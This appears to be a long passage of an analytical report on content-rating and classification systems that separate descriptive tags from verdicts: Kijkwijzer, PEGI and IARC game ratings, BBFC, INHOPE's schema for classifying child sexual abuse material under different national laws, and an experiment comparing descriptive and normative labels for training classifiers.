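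Some answers also require judgement, which NICAM guides with examples. A coder deciding whether a film portrays sex for "the greatest possible impact" can compare it with *Basic Instinct*, which does, and *Pretty Woman*, which doesn't. Excessive drinking means vulgar behaviour under the influence, and the drinking pirates in *Pippi Longstocking* are exempt. In Weinberg's terms, the examples make a standard more like a rule, though they work best for coders who have seen the same films.

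The form handles context better than RSACi's numeric scales could. Coders record whether all the violence is slapstick, as in *Home Alone*, and whether a talk-show host immediately disapproves of a fight. They also record whether a production explicitly rejects the racism it portrays, as *12 Angry Men* does, or is a comedy that gives every racist remark to a ridiculous anti-hero such as Basil Fawlty. A rule can combine these answers with the others, which an RSACi filter could not do.

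### How reliably coders apply the rules

Each year NICAM tests its roughly 300 coders on one film or television episode. It also compares a random sample of existing ratings with ratings of its own. *Evaluatie NICAM*, by the Dutch consultants Mulder, van Mil and colleagues (2020), compiles the results for four years.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders who classified the test title as NICAM did | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
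| Correct ratings, cinema | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Correct ratings, television | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Correct ratings, video on demand | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

The sampled ratings were mostly better than the test results. NICAM may choose test titles that are harder to rate than the average programme. The maximum rule may also help, since a wrong answer about swearing doesn't affect the age rating if violence sets it higher. Coders who fail the test have to retake it.

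An error rate of around one in ten in 2018 is respectable for people who rate their own employer's programmes, though it is a good deal higher than readers might expect from a "deterministic" system. The program always computes the same age from the same answers, but two coders may answer differently. The figures for video on demand also changed by as much as 20 percentage points from one year to the next, so a single year's figure is unreliable.

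From 2015 to 2018, the number of ratings rose from 5,285 to 8,092 a year, while NICAM's total annual spending on Kijkwijzer stayed between €733,000 and €749,000. Its average cost per rating fell from €139 to €91, excluding what companies spend on employing their coders.

### Whether the ages are right

Both reliability measures use NICAM's own answers as the correct ones. They don't measure validity, which Mulder and colleagues define as whether the questions lead to the intended ages. NICAM's Science Committee declared the questionnaire valid at the end of 2019. But this committee also formulates the criteria, and two of its four members had belonged to it since NICAM began, so its approval is weak evidence. Independent evidence would be hard to get because it would require finding out how films affect children of different ages.

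NICAM also compares its ratings of 48 films a year with those in Germany, Britain, Austria, Denmark and Sweden, and found that they largely agreed. Where its rating differed, it looked at the film again, but it never changed a rating as a result. The comparison is of limited use because some of the other boards judge whether a film is suitable for an age group, while Kijkwijzer is meant to estimate only possible harm.

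In a 2017 GfK survey of Dutch parents, 88% said they had used Kijkwijzer and 94% considered its age advice fairly or completely reliable, but only 60% often or always agreed with it. Parents can rely on a consistent rating without sharing the judgement behind it. For example, a parent who knows that Kijkwijzer is strict about fear can allow for that. The pictograms help by showing which type of content led to the age rating. These answers are the best evidence so far that explicit rules can produce verdicts people will act on, although they come from surveys that NICAM commissioned.

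### Complaints, penalties and who controls the rules

Anyone who disagrees with a rating can complain to NICAM, whose staff check whether the coder applied the rules correctly. If so, the staff explain the criteria to the person who complained. If not, they ask the company to correct the rating within three working days, and a company that refuses goes before a complaints committee. The committee gives a warning for a first offence in five years and a fine for a further one, usually between €250 and €1,000 but up to €75,000.

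The procedure therefore handles disputes about the answers much better than disputes about the rules. In 2004 a Dutch parents' association, Ouders & Coo, argued that films shown late in the evening were rated too low. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the responsible State Secretary found no sign that the ratings were inaccurate. But a rating can follow the rules accurately and still be too low for a parent who thinks the rules are lax.

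Complaints also reveal few of the errors. In 2018 NICAM changed 29 ratings after complaints, or 0.36% of that year's 8,092 ratings. Cinema films had the lowest error rate in that year's samples, at 7%, and the same rate across all ratings would mean more than 560 errors. The actual number is uncertain because Mulder and colleagues do not give the sample sizes, but a low complaint rate doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

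The companies that supply the answers also have a commercial interest in the result. Until January 2018, broadcasters could show programmes rated 16 only from ten in the evening, and a trial then moved the time to eight. Dutch criminal law bars cinemas from admitting children below a film's rated age. A coder who answers one question more leniently can therefore get their employer a larger audience.

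Industry representatives also hold every seat on NICAM's governing board except the independent chair's, and the board decides whether to adopt the Science Committee's advice. NICAM says it has acted on all the advice or taken note of it. Mulder and colleagues still questioned whether this arrangement balances public and commercial interests well enough. Separating the questionnaire answers from the rating rules would be a stronger safeguard if different parties controlled them.

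### One questionnaire for several rating boards

Kijkwijzer has a single policy. Game ratings are a better test of whether one description can serve several policies, because a game on a digital storefront goes on sale in many countries at once, and those countries' rating boards have different standards.

Pan European Game Information (PEGI), Europe's game rating system, rates boxed games much as Kijkwijzer rates its content, but adds a check. The publisher fills in a questionnaire, and a program computes a provisional age rating. According to PEGI, administrators then review the game itself before its release and approve or change the rating. NICAM reviews games provisionally rated 3 or 7, and a British body, the VSC Rating Board, reviews those rated 12, 16 or 18.

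Nobody could do this for every app, because mobile storefronts carry several hundred thousand games and storefronts for user-made games carry several million, according to PEGI (2026). Rating authorities from Europe, North America, Brazil, Australia and South Korea therefore formed the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which gives developers one questionnaire that combines the criteria of all its members. According to IARC's *FAQs*, each authority programs its own logic for turning the answers into a rating. This is the separated design described at the start of the report, with rating boards in place of products.

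Suppose a developer reports that players can bet play money at a card table. One board's rules might rate the game 12 and another's 18 (both ages are invented), and the developer wouldn't need to know why. The developer receives every rating at no charge as soon as the questionnaire is complete, and can usually reuse the result on other participating storefronts.

The questionnaire has to be detailed enough for the board that draws the finest distinctions. If only one board distinguishes red blood from green, every developer whose game has blood must still specify the color. IARC reports that the form takes a few minutes for a simple game, so the burden seems tolerable. The INHOPE hotlines face the same problem with criminal laws rather than rating standards.

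Storefronts must also agree to take part. In June 2026 PEGI listed two that did not use its ratings, Apple's iOS store and the PC games store Steam.

### Corrections after release

With IARC, rating authorities first check a game's rating after the game is on sale. Administrators search for keywords, look at the most downloaded games, and follow up on requests from consumers and publishers. A developer who thinks a rating is wrong can ask for a check and may have to supply video clips or a copy of the game. When an authority corrects a rating, IARC sends the change to the storefronts electronically. IARC restricts the system mainly to digital products because a rating printed on a box is hard to correct once the box is in a shop.

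Checking popular games first makes sense if the aim is to protect as many children as possible, because an error in a game with ten million players does more damage than one in a game with fifty. But it leaves most of the catalogue unchecked, and a sample of popular games can't show how accurate the ratings are overall.

How far an error spreads also depends on the layer where it occurs. A mistake in one board's logic affects only that board's ratings, but if a developer fails to disclose gambling, every board that considers gambling gives the wrong rating. Sharing one description saves a great deal of work, but the boards' ratings are then not independent checks on one another.

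### New rules and old answers

The history of Kijkwijzer and PEGI shows when a board can apply a new policy to old answers.

Kijkwijzer began with four age categories: all ages, 6, 12 and 16. It has since added 9, 14 and 18, for a total of seven, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing guide Dutch audiovisual classification system*. In principle, a program could apply new age boundaries to old questionnaire answers if those answers already distinguish a film for 14-year-olds from one for 12-year-olds.

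New subjects are harder to add because existing records may not identify them. In March 2007, coders began rating productions for misogyny under the discrimination criterion, according to NICAM's *Expansion of the Kijkwijzer classification system* (2007). The 2004 form had defined discrimination by race, religion, colour, nationality and ethnic background. It gave jokes about women as an example, but a coder who ticked the box didn't record which kind of discrimination occurred. No program could identify the misogynistic films from those records, so someone would have had to watch the films again. In 2018 the Science Committee proposed further changes to account for injured animals, and for suicide in series for young people.

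Since June 2026, PEGI has rated games with paid random items, or loot boxes, 16 by default and sometimes 18, as Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026) explains. Games with offers limited by time or quantity receive a 12, and those with blockchain items receive an 18. Germany had applied similar criteria since 2023, and they raised the rating of about one in three affected games.

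IARC already recorded whether a game sold random items, because its storefront labels include that information. A program could therefore have found many of the games that the new rule affects. PEGI nevertheless applies the rules only to new submissions. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), games keep their existing rating unless an update warrants a new one. Two games with the same loot boxes can therefore have different ratings because one came out a month earlier. PEGI may have good reasons for this, such as sparing publishers a sudden rule change for games already on sale. But at least for loot boxes, the delay in applying the new policy comes from PEGI's decision, not a lack of data.

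### Rules written by people and rules learned from past ratings

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates films and videos in the United Kingdom, also has one tool for tagging content and another for age ratings. Unlike IARC, the BBFC derived its age-rating logic from past ratings instead of writing out the rules.

The BBFC has tried several ways of dividing the work between people and software. CLEARD, a 2025 pilot, based ratings in several countries on a single expert viewing, which resembles IARC with a professional viewer in place of the developer. When the BBFC classified the HBO Max library in 2026, AI flagged issues in the programmes and people set the ratings. This reverses Kijkwijzer, where people describe the content and software determines the rating. A person who sets the rating can also consider things the tags leave out, such as a film's tone. The BBFC also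 has an agreement with the streaming service Prime Video, which rates its own titles, as Dutch broadcasters do.

To learn a policy layer, a developer collects titles $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that examiners have already rated. For each title there are tags $g(x_n)$ and a rating $R_n$. The developer then looks for the function that disagrees least with the examiners:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(g(x_n)),\, R_n\big)$$

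Here $L$ is a penalty for each disagreement, which can be larger when the predicted age is further from the examiner's. Nobody has to specify how much a joke softens a threat, because fitting the function to the examples can determine that, as long as the tags record both the joke and the threat. This is the main advantage of learning the function, since examiners often weigh things they would struggle to write down as a rule.

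The natural way for an outsider to check a learned policy layer is to compare its output with examiners' ratings on titles it hasn't seen. This gives a clear figure for agreement, which a written rule doesn't supply by itself. But an overall figure can hide important failures. If one title in twenty deserves an 18, a tool that never gives an 18 can still be right 95% of the time. The comparison also treats past ratings as correct, so a tool can score well by reproducing the examiners' inconsistencies.

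A written rule lets an outsider check a single decision, as a recent case in Flanders shows. The Flemish system, which is separate from Kijkwijzer, has a published guide. A violent programme gets an age rating of 10 if it has at least one feature from a list that includes brief, repeated, mild violence. It gets a 12 if it has at least two from a more severe list, which includes repeated mild to serious violence and serious injuries. The public broadcaster VRT had given five of the six episodes of a Finnish drama series a 10 and the last a 12. Inspectors from the Flemish media regulator watched the series and concluded that a 12 was more appropriate for episodes 1, 4 and 5 as well, citing repeated violence and visible serious injuries (VRM, 2026). They also objected to VRT's age rating of 6 for fear in two episodes and to missing pictograms for coarse language in four.

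VRT and the inspectors could disagree about a particular episode and a specific line of the guide. If a learned tool had produced the 10, the inspectors could have rated the episodes themselves and found a mismatch, but they couldn't have identified the step that went wrong. With access to the tool, they could have removed one tag at a time to see when the rating changed. This would show which tags affected the rating, but not whether the BBFC or anyone else had decided that they should.

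Under the Flemish guide, someone still has to decide whether violence is "mild" or "serious". A learned policy can also be readable. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to safety labels were simple enough to show which topics an annotator ignored, and a rating board could require a similarly simple form, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

A learned policy layer also makes rules harder to change. If a board decides that cannabis no longer warrants a 15, the tool will keep giving a 15 until the developer retrains it on new examples or adds a written exception.

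Outsiders can check a written rule only if the board publishes it. IARC's policy layer is written logic, but developers can open the questionnaire only inside a participating storefront, and IARC has no central website of ratings. A parent can see a game's age rating and content descriptors in the store, but would also need the developer's answers and the board's program to work out why the game got a 12.

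## One set of labels for many criminal laws in the INHOPE schema

INHOPE, the network of hotlines that take reports of child sexual abuse material, wants one set of labels that works under the criminal laws of about fifty countries. A mistake could leave a record of a child's abuse online or send the police a report about a legal image. IARC's questionnaire also serves several rating boards, but a mistake there at worst gives a game the wrong age rating.

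According to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, 57 hotlines in 52 countries exchanged 4,781,125 records of suspected material that year and confirmed 67% of them as illegal. A record is one image or video at one web address. The hotlines exchange records through a secure platform called ICCAM. It passes each report to the country that hosts the content, where an analyst reviews it under national law. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2024* lists four possible results of this review: baseline (illegal everywhere), national (illegal in the host country), not illegal, and undetermined.

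A "national" result is a harm verdict under one country's policy, and it is of little use elsewhere. This matters because, as INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) reports, operators relaunch content in a new jurisdiction immediately after a takedown. An analyst in the new host country can see that the material broke another country's law, but must still review it to find out whether it breaks their own.

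The laws differ a good deal between countries. *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024) compared 61 countries on 18 types of content and conduct. Computer-generated material, for example, was illegal in 40 countries, not illegal in 7, and dependent on context in 4. Kuo and Raidma had no information for the other 10.

### From labels to a legal answer

INHOPE's Universal Classification Schema is a taxonomy with a written definition for each label. INHOPE's *The Global Standard Project & Hotlines* describes the analyst's job as recording "what is in the image and not only illegality". The labels fall into three groups: features used to judge severity under the law, context that may help investigators identify a victim, and demographic details for statistics and for training software.

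An abstract example is enough to show the idea. Suppose an item has labels A and C but not B, and three invented countries have these laws:

| Country | Law | Result for the item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bans anything with A | Illegal |
| 2 | Bans A only together with B | Not illegal |
| 3 | Bans A unless C is present | Not illegal |

If the site moves from country 3 to country 1, a program can work out the new answer from the old labels without anyone viewing the item again. In the notation used earlier, each country $c$ applies its own rule $f_c$ to the same description $g(x)$.

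INHOPE's *What is the Universal Classification Schema?* sets out a plan for producing the rules that map labels to each country's law. Hotline analysts first build a labelled dataset that covers every possible combination of labels. Hotlines and police in each country then classify the same images under their own law, and INHOPE derives the mapping from their answers. This resembles the BBFC's approach of learning rules from past ratings, except that INHOPE's examples are meant to cover all the cases rather than only those that happened to come in.

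The mapping can work only if the labels capture everything the law cares about. Formally, for any two items $x$ and $x'$, and for every country $c$,

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; y_c(x) = y_c(x')$$

where $y_c$ is the correct legal answer in that country. If a national expert correctly calls one image illegal and another lawful, and both have identical labels, then no rule over those labels can be right about both. The dataset could reveal such failures, but only if it holds at least two images for each combination. With one image apiece, the mapping would fit the experts' answers perfectly and show nothing about its own errors.

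Covering "every possible combination" would also take a lot of work. Twenty yes-or-no labels (an invented number) would allow $2^{20}$ combinations, or more than a million. Most would never occur, and a given law probably ignores most of the labels. If it depends on only five of them, only 32 combinations need to be considered. It would therefore make sense for national experts to list the labels their statute depends on before anyone classifies images, and then use the images to check the list.

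### What INHOPE planned and what it has reported

INHOPE published its first timetable before the schema's launch in March 2023 and a later one in *The future of the Universal Classification Schema*, dated March 2024. The last and most ambitious step is a program that would show, as an analyst labels an item, whether it is legal in each country where INHOPE operates.

| Step | Planned date | Reported by July 2026 |
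|---|---|---|
| Shared labels | March 2023 | Version 1 in March 2023, Version 2 in March 2024, Version 3 in June 2025 |
| Labelling inside ICCAM | July 2023, later mid-2024 | Available, but optional |
| Complete labelled dataset | End of 2024 | New project to add at least 50,000 annotations |
| Mapping to national laws | After the dataset | Written comparison of the laws of 61 countries |
| Automated legal assessment | After the mapping | Not among ICCAM's announced features |

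Version 3 brought refined labels, clearer definitions and richer metadata fields, according to INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*. The announcement doesn't list the changed labels, and INHOPE supplies copies of the schema only on request, so outsiders can't examine the wording as Weinberg and others did with RSACi. When a definition changes, somebody has to check whether items labelled under the old one still fit, and whether each country's rule still gives the right answer.

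In April 2026, INHOPE (2026) announced the third version of ICCAM, which lets analysts annotate material with the schema in a workflow that is "available but not mandatory". The same release lets hotlines set up presets based on their national classification systems. The presets are useful because they make it faster to reach a verdict under one country's law, but that is the older way of working. A month before the announcement, INHOPE's executive director had listed faster adoption of the schema among the goals for the year (Woolfe (2026), in *Opening from the Executive Director*).

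Project SOAR followed in July, which INHOPE (2026) describes as 18 months of further training and annotation. Its target of 50,000 annotations is about 1% of the records that hotlines exchanged in 2025. That could be enough to build a mapping if the examples are well chosen, but it will leave most records without schema labels for some time. By mid-2026, INHOPE had a working vocabulary and a place to enter it, but the automatic legal answer, the part that would test the separation of tags from verdicts, was still being planned.

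### Two systems already in use

A smaller version of the idea has existed since 2021. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, records the victim's age band, the type of activity and other details for each image. It stores these with the image's *hash*, a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise copies without keeping the picture. The IWF's *IntelliGrade FAQs* explains that the hotline can use this one collection to produce lists of hashes that fit the law in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

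This is a case of one description serving several criminal laws, which makes INHOPE's plan more believable. But it is a much easier case than INHOPE's, because the five countries have related legal traditions and the labels come from one organisation, whose staff can discuss hard cases with each other. INHOPE would need the same consistency from hotlines in 52 countries.

The other system avoids mapping altogether. INTERPOL keeps a list of hashes known as Baseline, limited to severe abuse of real children who appear prepubescent. Three independent reviewers must confirm that an item qualifies, and INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content* states that everything on the list is illegal in all 196 member countries. If $S_c$ is the set of items that country $c$ bans, Baseline stays inside the overlap of all of them:

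$$B \subseteq \bigcap_c S_c$$

Baseline is a verdict that everyone already shares, so an internet provider can act on it without knowing any country's law in detail. But material can fall outside Baseline and still be a serious crime in most countries, and the schema is meant for that material. Whether the schema is worth the extra work depends partly on how much of this material there is, and the published figures give only limited evidence. Analysts judged 91% of the victims in 2025 to be prepubescent, so much of the material probably meets Baseline's age criterion, though it may fail the others.

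### Ages that analysts have to estimate

A victim's age is a matter of fact, but an analyst who has only an image must usually guess it, so INHOPE reports the "apparent" ages of victims.

Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017), in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, measured how well people agree when they classify this material. Four employees of a British police force and one experienced researcher independently classified images from a completed criminal case, with between 1,212 and 2,233 images for each pair of coders. The coders showed considerable agreement but also considerable disagreement. In later discussions, the police employees attributed most of their difficulties to the victim's stage of development and to ambiguous context. None of the four did this work in their current jobs, so trained hotline analysts may well do better. Training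 has limits, though, since an earlier study cited in the paper found that doctors were no better than lay people at telling older adolescents from adults.

As with IARC's questionnaire, a wrong answer carries over into every verdict based on it. Countries also handle doubt about age differently. Kuo and Raidma describe some that act if a person could be under 18 and others that need evidence of the person's real age. One number isn't enough for both, so a usable record would have to keep the apparent age separate from any confirmed age and include how sure the analyst was.

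Recording ages in bands causes another problem. IWF uses six bands, including 11–13 and 14–15. If a law treated 14-year-olds and 15-year-olds differently, a record that gave only the band wouldn't show which rule applied, and someone would have to review the material again.

### Laws that depend on more than the image

Kuo and Raidma found that medical images were not illegal in 42 of the 61 countries, but in several of these, the same image becomes illegal once someone takes it out of its medical setting and puts it online. Attaching sexual comments to an otherwise lawful picture makes the material illegal in 21 countries but not in 22. In the rest, the answer is uncertain or depends on further context.

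This is awkward for any system built on hashes. A hash identifies a file wherever it appears, so a label stored with the hash applies to every copy, even when the caption and surrounding page differ. Labels that depend only on the file can therefore be permanent, while those that depend on context hold for a single web address and need a fresh check each time the file turns up.

Some laws also depend on what a person did or intended. In one country, anyone who produces an image of a person under 18 can be guilty whatever the person looks like, but someone who merely possesses it is guilty only if the age is evident from the image and its context. The same file, in the same country, has two answers. The rule a court applies is closer to

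$$y = f_c(g(x), s)$$

where $s$ stands for the setting, the act and the intention, none of which an analyst can read off the image alone. I would not call this fatal to the project.

A hotline has a narrower job than a court, since it only needs to know whether a host should take the material down, and others decide whether the person is guilty. But in 8 of the 49 countries where Kuo and Raidma surveyed hotlines, analysts must pass reports to the police for assessment, so a program's output there could only be advice.

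The mapping could also misstate national laws, because INHOPE plans to build it from the answers of hotlines and police, which don't always follow the letter of the law. For example, some otherwise lawful images belong to a series that includes illegal ones. These images are not illegal in 28 countries, but hotlines in 6 of those countries treat them as illegal anyway. The hotlines may have good reasons, including the images' value to investigators, but a mapping built from their answers would present their practice as national law.

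### Categories taken from the law

A working group of police, hotlines, charities and technology companies spent nine months combining existing classification schemes. INHOPE's *Global Standard Project* says it standardised the terms "relevant to determining the illegality" of material. Features were included largely because a law somewhere depends on them, rather than drawn from a neutral inventory of what an image can contain. Kijkwijzer's questions similarly came from a theory of harm.

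For this purpose that is mostly a strength, since labels that no law or investigator needs would waste analysts' time. The drawback is that the labels may need to change when the law does. In June 2026 the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced agreement on an updated EU directive that criminalises new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases. The longer time limits need no new labels, but a new offence might, as NICAM's misogyny criterion did.

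The vocabulary is openly evaluative in one respect. INHOPE insists on "child sexual abuse material" and rejects "child pornography" because it can suggest consent, though 46 of the 61 countries still use that term or a similar one in their laws. "Abuse" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, but this doesn't make the labels less reliable, because the people who use them share the same moral judgment. They disagree about ages, settings and where the law draws its lines.

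### Uses that need no legal mapping

Hotlines confirmed 3,235,179 records as illegal in 2025. All of them received the same verdict, so police can't use it to decide which to open first, but they can use labels. INHOPE's *How can you use the Universal Classification Schema?* lists sorting urgent cases and identifying victims among the schema's main uses, and both depend on details that the verdict "illegal" leaves out.

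Labels can also spare people from seeing the material. ICCAM already flags items that an analyst has assessed before, but 28% of the content exchanged in 2025 was new, or about 6,000 items for each of the network's 220 analysts if divided evenly. Good labels let a colleague abroad, or an investigator searching for a particular victim, rule out many items without opening them.

None of this has to wait for the automated legal assessment. When Save the Children Finland hosted a course on the schema in Helsinki in March 2026, 15 of the 18 participants were police officers, according to INHOPE's *Universal Classification Schema Training Hosted in Finland* (2026). Finnish officers can apply Finnish law without a program, but they need shared terms to describe a case to police in another country.

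## An experiment on judging facts and judging rule violations

INHOPE's planned legal mapping, Kijkwijzer and IARC all assume that if a person reports the facts and a program applies the rule, the result should match the verdict of a person who applies the rule directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with four invented rules in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that the two methods gave different verdicts. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first noticed the problem while gathering data for another project on how models can justify their predictions.

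### Four codes and two groups of labellers

The researchers wrote four short codes after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. An item breaks a code if it has any one of three features.

| Setting | Items | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
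| Meal | Photographs of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photographs of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Posts from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 items, and 3,373 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the *descriptive* condition, labellers answered yes or no for each feature and never saw the code. The researchers then worked out a verdict from the answers. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the verdict is

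$$y = \max(a_1, a_2, a_3)$$

This is Kijkwijzer's maximum rule with two possible ratings instead of seven. In the *normative* condition, other labellers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the item is a plate of pancakes with syrup and a few berries. In the descriptive condition, 9 of the 20 labellers say it has a high sugar content, and 3 others say only that it has too little fruit. Twelve labellers have reported at least one feature, so the descriptive violation rate is 60%. If 9 of the 20 labellers who read the meal policy say the pancakes break it, the normative violation rate is 45%, and the gap is 15 percentage points.

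### How far the verdicts differed

The average gap, ignoring its direction, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of this gap is chance, because two groups of 20 people answering the same question will differ by about 13 points on average if opinion on the item divides evenly. The signed difference is a better measure because chance differences mostly cancel out over 2,000 items. On that measure, the descriptive route yielded more violations in all four settings, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

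The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but on only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to one item in twenty by chance, so 3.5% is not clear evidence of an effect on individual comments. Comments are the setting closest to content moderation, so the gap in moderation systems may not be as large as the one for meals.

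The two groups generally differed more on disputed items. Balagopalan and colleagues counted an item as disputed if at least 20% of its descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, and the two groups differed significantly on 63% of disputed meals. Disputed items are also the ones people are most likely to appeal. The researchers had picked items that could arguably have at least one of the features, so the average gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary day's uploads, most of which are plainly harmless.

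The labellers who had read the code also reported fewer features than those who had no rule in view, and this was true for 11 of the 12 features. Labellers are apparently less willing to call a dog aggressive when they have to decide whether it may live in an apartment building than when they are only describing the photograph.

This last result in one way supports separating tags from verdicts. The normative group's feature answers already reflect a particular policy, so they would be a poor basis for applying a different one. A company that wants to reuse tags should collect them from people who don't know the rule. Kijkwijzer's coders answer questions about content but know that the answers will determine an age rating, so they fit neither group.

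### Explanations that the researchers checked

The normative group had more information than the other group, because they saw the code and so knew what the judgement was for. What counts as "high skin exposure" may differ between an office and a party. A third group of labellers therefore answered the feature questions without seeing the rule but with some context, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or whether the meals were "healthy and wholesome".

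Their verdicts still differed from the normative ones. The context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers for meals and dogs. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%, so telling people they were looking for "respectful" posts moved their answers further from the verdicts of people who had read the rule.

The researchers also found no significant effect in two smaller checks, each on a subsample. In one, they asked people whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it. In the other, they asked about the features before the verdict instead of after. An older study they cite, by Simon and Mahan, found an effect in the opposite direction: jurors who first estimated the likelihood that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to find the defendant guilty. That study also involved deliberation among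 jurors, but it is a reason to doubt that describing first always leads to harsher verdicts.

### What happened to trained models

The researchers next trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, with the normative labels as the correct answers. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate in all four settings and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model trained on descriptive labels improved it by only 2.1%.

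Each of these classifiers predicted the verdict and the three features side by side, directly from the image or text, with no separate policy layer to derive the verdict from the predicted features. The experiment therefore measures how much harsher classifiers become when trained on verdicts that a rule derived from descriptions. A separated system with the same any-feature rule would probably be just as harsh, but nobody tried one with a different rule.

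Using the normative labels as the correct answers also decided in advance which kind of label would do better. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce human judgement, which is how Balagopalan and colleagues define the task. But a school that wants its meal policy applied exactly as written might prefer the descriptive answers and consider the normative group too lenient.

### Competing explanations for the leniency

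Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". They point out that many human institutions don't first find the facts and then apply the rules. A jury usually gives a verdict without first reporting its findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes out the reasons.

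They suggest that the two groups see different consequences in a mistake. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the building's rules may harm its owner, while wrongly saying that it looks aggressive only misdescribes a picture. People who worry about false accusations will set a higher threshold of evidence for saying yes. This fits the finding that close calls tended to become non-violations. But Balagopalan told MIT News that the team had not explicitly tested why the gap arises.

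Another possible explanation is that people consider what a rule is for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people short stories in which a rule's wording and its purpose could conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance. A disabled customer who brings a well-behaved service dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Another customer brings a squawking parrot, which the wording permits even though it causes a disturbance. Both wording and purpose affected whether people said the customer had broken the rule.

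The same thinking could have made the normative group more lenient. A labeller might agree that a large fruit salad contains a lot of sugar and still doubt that a school meant to ban it. The results from the group with added context don't rule this out, because its members only reported features and had no chance to excuse an item that had a listed feature.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the cause is fear of false accusations, an engineer can raise the policy layer's threshold for evidence. If people are considering the rule's purpose, the system may need another tag, such as "service dog", which a higher threshold won't supply. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the penalty for breaking the code while keeping its purpose the same.

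Some of the features may also have been poor tags. "High", "significant", "large" and "well groomed" all require the labeller to choose a cut-off, much as RSACi's "gratuitous" required raters to decide what a story justified. The researchers deliberately included subjective features and left out terms such as "sexually provocative", but they did not compare vague features with precise ones. Labellers might have agreed much more closely on "the skirt ends above the knee", whether or not they were shown a rule.

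### How an "any feature" rule multiplies errors

The form of the rule can also make the descriptive route harsher, even if nobody is biased. Suppose a meal has none of the three features, and a labeller has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes to each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^3 = 0.271$$

The rule therefore reports a violation 27% of the time, though each answer is wrong only 10% of the time. With ten features, the figure would be 65%. If a labeller's mistakes tended to occur together, these rates would be lower, and if they always occurred together, both rates would be 10%.

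A rule that required all three features would have the opposite problem. If labellers recognised each real feature 90% of the time, they would report all three only 73% of the time, and the system would miss more than a quarter of the violations. So the harshness seen in the experiment is partly due to codes in which any one feature is enough for a violation.

Compounding happens only when the rule combines the answers, so it doesn't easily explain by itself why people reported 11 of the 12 features less often under the normative condition. Another possible explanation is that labellers who had just said a meal was acceptable avoided ticking features that would contradict that verdict. But if that were the only reason, asking about the features first should have produced more violations, and the check on question order found no significant difference.

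More plausibly, the rule enlarges a real difference in how people answer. Suppose labellers wrongly report each absent feature as present 10% of the time when describing and 6% of the time when judging. Applying the same rule to both sets of answers gives 27% and 17% false violations, so a 4-point difference per feature becomes a 10-point difference in the verdict.

Designers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how to treat doubtful answers. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check on customer-service agents, AI programs that can change records such as flight bookings. Before a change goes through, a model answers several yes-or-no questions, and a logical formula combines the answers. Each answer counts as yes unless the model puts the probability of yes at 5% or less, so one slightly doubtful answer doesn't block a change that must meet several conditions. The proposed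 change gets the benefit of the doubt, as the meals and dogs apparently did from the normative labellers.

### Fitting the rule to people's verdicts

If the any-feature rule is too harsh, an engineer could keep the descriptive tags and learn a better rule from a sample of normative verdicts. This is the BBFC's approach to age ratings, applied to rule violations. A simple version is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma\big(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3\big)$$

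Here $s_i$ is the share of labellers who reported feature $i$, the weights $w_i$ set how much each feature counts, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Lowering $b$ makes the rule more lenient on every item.

With yes-or-no tags, three features allow only eight combinations, and the fitted rule can only permit or forbid each one as a whole. To be more lenient about slightly sweet meals, it would have to permit every meal whose only fault is sugar. Shares or scores let the rule treat a meal that 55% of people call sugary differently from one that 95% call sugary.

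A fitted rule could remove a consistent tendency to be too harsh, but the gap varied between items, and those with the same descriptive violation rate often had quite different normative rates. Some of that variation is chance, and the individual feature shares carry more information than the combined rate. But as with INHOPE's mapping, no rule can get both meals right if they have identical tags and people judge them differently. Fitting may still get fairly close, as it did for Oesterling and colleagues. People may also reject verdicts that a written rule produces, and PolicyShiftBench directly measures their agreement with such labels.

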